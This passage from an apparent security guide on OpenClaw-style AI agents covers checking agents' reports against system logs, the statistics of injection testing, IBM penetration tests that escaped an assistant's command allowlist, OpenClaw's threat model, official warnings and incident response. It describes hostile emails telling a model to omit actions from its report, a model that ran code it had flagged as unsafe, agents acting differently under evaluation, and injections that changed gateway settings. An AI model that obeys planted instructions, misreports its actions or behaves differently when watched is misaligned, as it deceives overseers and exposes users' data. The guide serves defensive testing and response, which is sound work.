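Asking the agent afterwards whether it sent anything is not a reliable check, because the model writes its answer from the text in its context, which does not include everything that happened on the machine. When a skill's script deleted the agent's working folder in Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent could still have reported truthfully that the lookup it was asked for had succeeded. A hostile email can also instruct the model to leave something out of its report.

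The tester should look for the effects directly in the mail provider's sent folder, the test server's log, the database's access log and the files on disk. Successful jobs should be checked the same way. If the worker agent reports that it has booked a meeting, the tester should check that the meeting is in the calendar.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian agency ASD's ACSC with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends independent monitoring that checks agents' reports against system logs. It also advises running agents where they cannot write to the logs. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the gateway's disk, so an unsandboxed command may be able to change them.

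OpenClaw always redacts secrets that it recognises in logs and transcripts, though it may miss some pasted ones. A tester who searches a transcript for a fake key may therefore find nothing, even if the model received the key.

ASD's ACSC also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. An agent given a mailbox full of messages from "Test User 1" could act more carefully than it would in real use, which is another reason to make the invented material realistic.

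### What 300 failed attacks prove

A few repetitions are enough to test ordinary code, such as the account check, but tests that depend on the model need many more because the same prompt can lead to different actions.

Suppose the tester makes *n* independent attempts to hijack the agent and none succeeds. By the formula for repeated attempts, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

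(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If all *n* attempted attacks fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate *p* is close to 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 300 attempts, the upper bound is about 1%. At a true rate of 1%, a tester would see 300 failures in a row about 5% of the time. A tester who tries only 20 attacks by hand, all without success, can rule out only rates above about 14%.

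If one of the 300 attacks succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. That small increase understates the problem, because a real attacker could send the successful attack repeatedly. The operator should fix the weakness and restart the count. The operator should also restart it after switching to a new model, installing a major update or changing a setting.

The bound applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Sending the agent one email 300 times provides very little evidence about how it would respond to a differently worded email, and many variations on one idea provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated attacks.

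Even a true attack success rate of 1% may be too high, because the chance that at least one of 50 independent attacks in a year succeeds would then be about 40%.

ASD's ACSC is more pessimistic about such tests. It says that small differences in wording can change the results and that current methods only partly reproduce real conditions. It says these limitations can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Testing is still useful because one successful attack proves that an attack path exists. A test that finds no successful attack is much weaker evidence that the agent is secure, and an operator should not grant more permissions because of it.

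### Two break-ins by professional testers

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two in 2025 on proprietary agents. One was the bug-fixing assistant whose makers treated a developer's tag as consent to everything the assistant did. The other was a platform where customers could build and publish their own chat agents.

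The testers first listed who might attack the assistant. An outside contributor could read the code and file bug reports, while an owner could also change the code. They then listed what each attacker might want, such as inserting a weakness into someone else's program, reading private code or taking over the machines that ran the assistant. The testers had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, but thought a determined attacker could have managed without either.

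An outside contributor had enough access to attack the assistant. The assistant often accepted a false error report even when it contradicted the code. It also posted detailed replies even when an injection failed, and anyone could install it on their own project to practise before attacking a more valuable one.

The assistant could run only commands on an allowlist. Its developers had built the list from the commands it used most often in benchmark tests, but several of those commands could start other programs through little-known features. Another fault made the software skip its list of forbidden patterns once a command matched the allowlist. The testers used these gaps to open a connection from the assistant's container to their own server. From the container, they could reach storage that held copies of other customers' code.

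On the second platform, the model identified the code the testers requested as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page let users run their own tools without involving the model, so the model could not block them. Data could also remain in storage after a container closed, so one customer might find files from another's session.

The assistant's developers had relied on the company's existing monitoring to notice an attack, but it raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The example company's monitoring could miss an attack for the same reason, since its mail server also trusts the assistant. A tester should therefore check whether anyone receives a warning and, after a successful attack, find out what else an attacker could reach.

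Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for all agents: sandboxes, detailed access rules, checks on inputs and outputs, and logging. The logs should include what the model wrote while choosing each action, because ordinary system logs record the action but not what led to it. Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, but they do show that a company's internal reviews can miss them. An employer buying a hosted assistant should therefore ask the vendor for the results of such a test.

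### What OpenClaw's maintainers leave to the operator

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, still marked as a draft as of November 2026, uses MITRE's catalogue to list the attacks the project expects. It rates three threats critical: direct prompt injection, malicious skills and credential theft through such skills. It also lists protections the project has yet to add, including a sandbox for skills, encryption of stored tokens and a list of permitted web addresses for the page-fetching tool. An operator who needs one of these has to supply it some other way.

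The document describes a Docker sandbox as the default for tools, which conflicts with reports that version 2.0 leaves sandboxing off. An operator should check the installed version rather than rely on either description.

OpenClaw's maintainers also say they will not treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. If a hostile email causes the example assistant to send out the customer list with a mail tool it is allowed to use, OpenClaw has worked as designed under this rule, and the operator should not expect a fix.

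This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since no patch can make a model ignore every hostile instruction. The project issues a fix when an injection gets past a boundary. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes one such case. OpenClaw kept a list of settings the model was not allowed to change, but developers added new settings without updating the list. An injection could then lead the model to make lasting changes to how the gateway ran commands or forwarded credentials.

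OpenClaw also treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator. If an agent's commands can write to those files, an outsider who hijacks the agent gains a trusted operator's power.

### Official warnings and the case for cautious use

Several authorities have advised against giving these agents access to anything sensitive. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that in February the Dutch data protection authority called OpenClaw a "Trojan horse" and urged individuals and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems.

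In March, Chinese authorities went further and moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies and banks. Such a restriction makes sense where one successful attack could affect many people and nobody can inspect every employee's settings. But it also prevents harmless uses, such as summarising public web pages.

CISA (2026), the American cyber agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. Under the guidance, organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. They should give agents little autonomy at first and add more as experience allows. They should also consider whether they need an agent for the task at all.

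Others accept wider use with strict controls. *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets conditions that include simulated attacks on high-risk work before deployment and a log of all tool use. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) argue in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that people without technical training can protect themselves by following simple steps. They also provide an OpenClaw skill that applies many of the recommended settings automatically.

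The practical argument for this approach is that many people will keep using OpenClaw whatever the authorities advise, and better settings would reduce the harm. OpenClaw claimed more than three million users by April, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). But Zheng and colleagues also cite evidence that makes their solution harder to trust. In a study of 47 attack scenarios, OpenClaw's default protections stopped only 17% of attacks on average. Another study, of 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub, found that more than 80% of those flagged as suspicious were flagged by only one of three scanners. A beginner who installs a security skill therefore has to trust a stranger's code, and the scanners are little help in judging it.

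All of these positions would keep an agent away from important systems unless someone has carefully restricted what it can do. They differ mainly on whether users can be trusted to do that. The number of gateways that people left open in early 2026 supports the stricter view for beginners, at least for software with so many settings.

Under a strict reading of the joint guidance, neither of the example company's agents qualifies, because one reads the customers' mail and the other uses the customer database. A scheduled script with a read-only key could fetch the monthly report without an agent, so no language model would need access to the cloud account. The company could begin with an agent that only arranges meetings and receives only free times from the calendar.

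If the director still wants to connect the customer database, the limit of 20 records a day gives a rough measure of the risk. The director should ask how much harm losing 20 customers' details every day would do, and how many days might pass before anyone noticed. If the company could not accept that harm, it should leave the database disconnected, even if the agent has passed every test.

### Responding to a compromise

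Suppose a customer calls the example company to ask why its agent has just sent new bank details for an invoice. Nobody at the company told it to. The staff do not yet know whether a hostile email misled the agent or an intruder controls the gateway, so they should act as if an intruder does.

After a compromise, the operator should isolate the agent first. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* advises stopping the gateway, limiting it to connections from its own machine and switching off risky direct messages and groups. On a Mac, the operator may also have to stop the app that supervises the gateway. Disconnecting the machine from the network is safer if the intruder may have other programs running on it. The operator should change passwords only after isolating the agent, because an intruder who still controls the gateway could read the new ones.

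It is best not to restart the machine or delete its container yet. OpenClaw writes its log to a temporary folder by default, and many systems empty that folder when they restart. Deleting a container can destroy whatever the attack left inside it.

Next, the staff should revoke the agent's access from a different device that the company trusts. Stopping the gateway does not disable credentials that an intruder has already copied. The staff should start with the mailbox, because an intruder can use it to reset other passwords, and then move on to the cloud key and the customer database. After that, they need to cancel the remaining tokens and the model key, and change the gateway's password. They should also open each chat app and remove the agent from its linked devices, since a copied session can keep working after a password change.

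Changing a token may not end connections that are already open. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes an OpenClaw flaw in which replacing a device's token left its active sessions running. If a service has a command to sign out all sessions, staff should use it, then try the old credential to confirm that it fails.

Once the staff have cut off access, they can preserve the evidence, which includes the gateway's logs, the session transcripts, the configuration, the memory files and the list of scheduled jobs. OpenClaw version 2.0 moved sessions into a database, but OpenClaw still directs operators to transcripts in text files, so copying the whole state folder is safest. The copy may contain working secrets and needs the same protection as the original. Records from the mail, chat and cloud services matter even more, because an intruder on the gateway could not easily alter them.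 Some services delete old logs automatically, so the staff should download these records soon.

The evidence should show when the compromise began, what the attacker sent, what the agent did and whether outsiders could reach the gateway. The starting date determines which backup is safe to use. The compromise may have begun long before the false invoice if the attacker planted a note and waited.

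The company should then rebuild the agent on a clean machine with current software rather than repair the old installation. OpenClaw recommends keeping the agent's working folder, without credentials, in a private Git repository. From that repository, the staff can restore the last version that someone approved before the attack began, and read any later notes before adding them. Restoring a full backup is riskier because it may bring back a planted instruction. If nobody can tell when the attack began, the agent should start with an empty memory. Staff will have to repeat details such as a customer's preference for mornings, but that is a minor inconvenience.

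The staff should check the configuration as carefully as the memory, comparing approved copies with the current network settings, sender lists, plugins and permission to run commands outside the sandbox. They should then run the security audit and repeat the test plan, adding the attack that succeeded. They should give the rebuilt agent new credentials only after it passes.

Someone should warn the company's contacts as soon as the agent is isolated, while colleagues handle the rest of the response. The warning has to go through another channel, because an intruder may still control the compromised account and contacts have no reason to trust a warning from it. Phone calls are best for anyone who received a payment request. The caller should name the account and the dates, ask the person not to act on messages from that period, and give them a known number for checking any future request.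 Customers whose records may have leaked need a warning too, even if the agent never wrote to them.

The staff can do this only if they have the phone numbers. If the only list is in the customer database, they may have just locked themselves out of it, so the company should keep a current copy of the list offline and use that copy when it practises the whole response.
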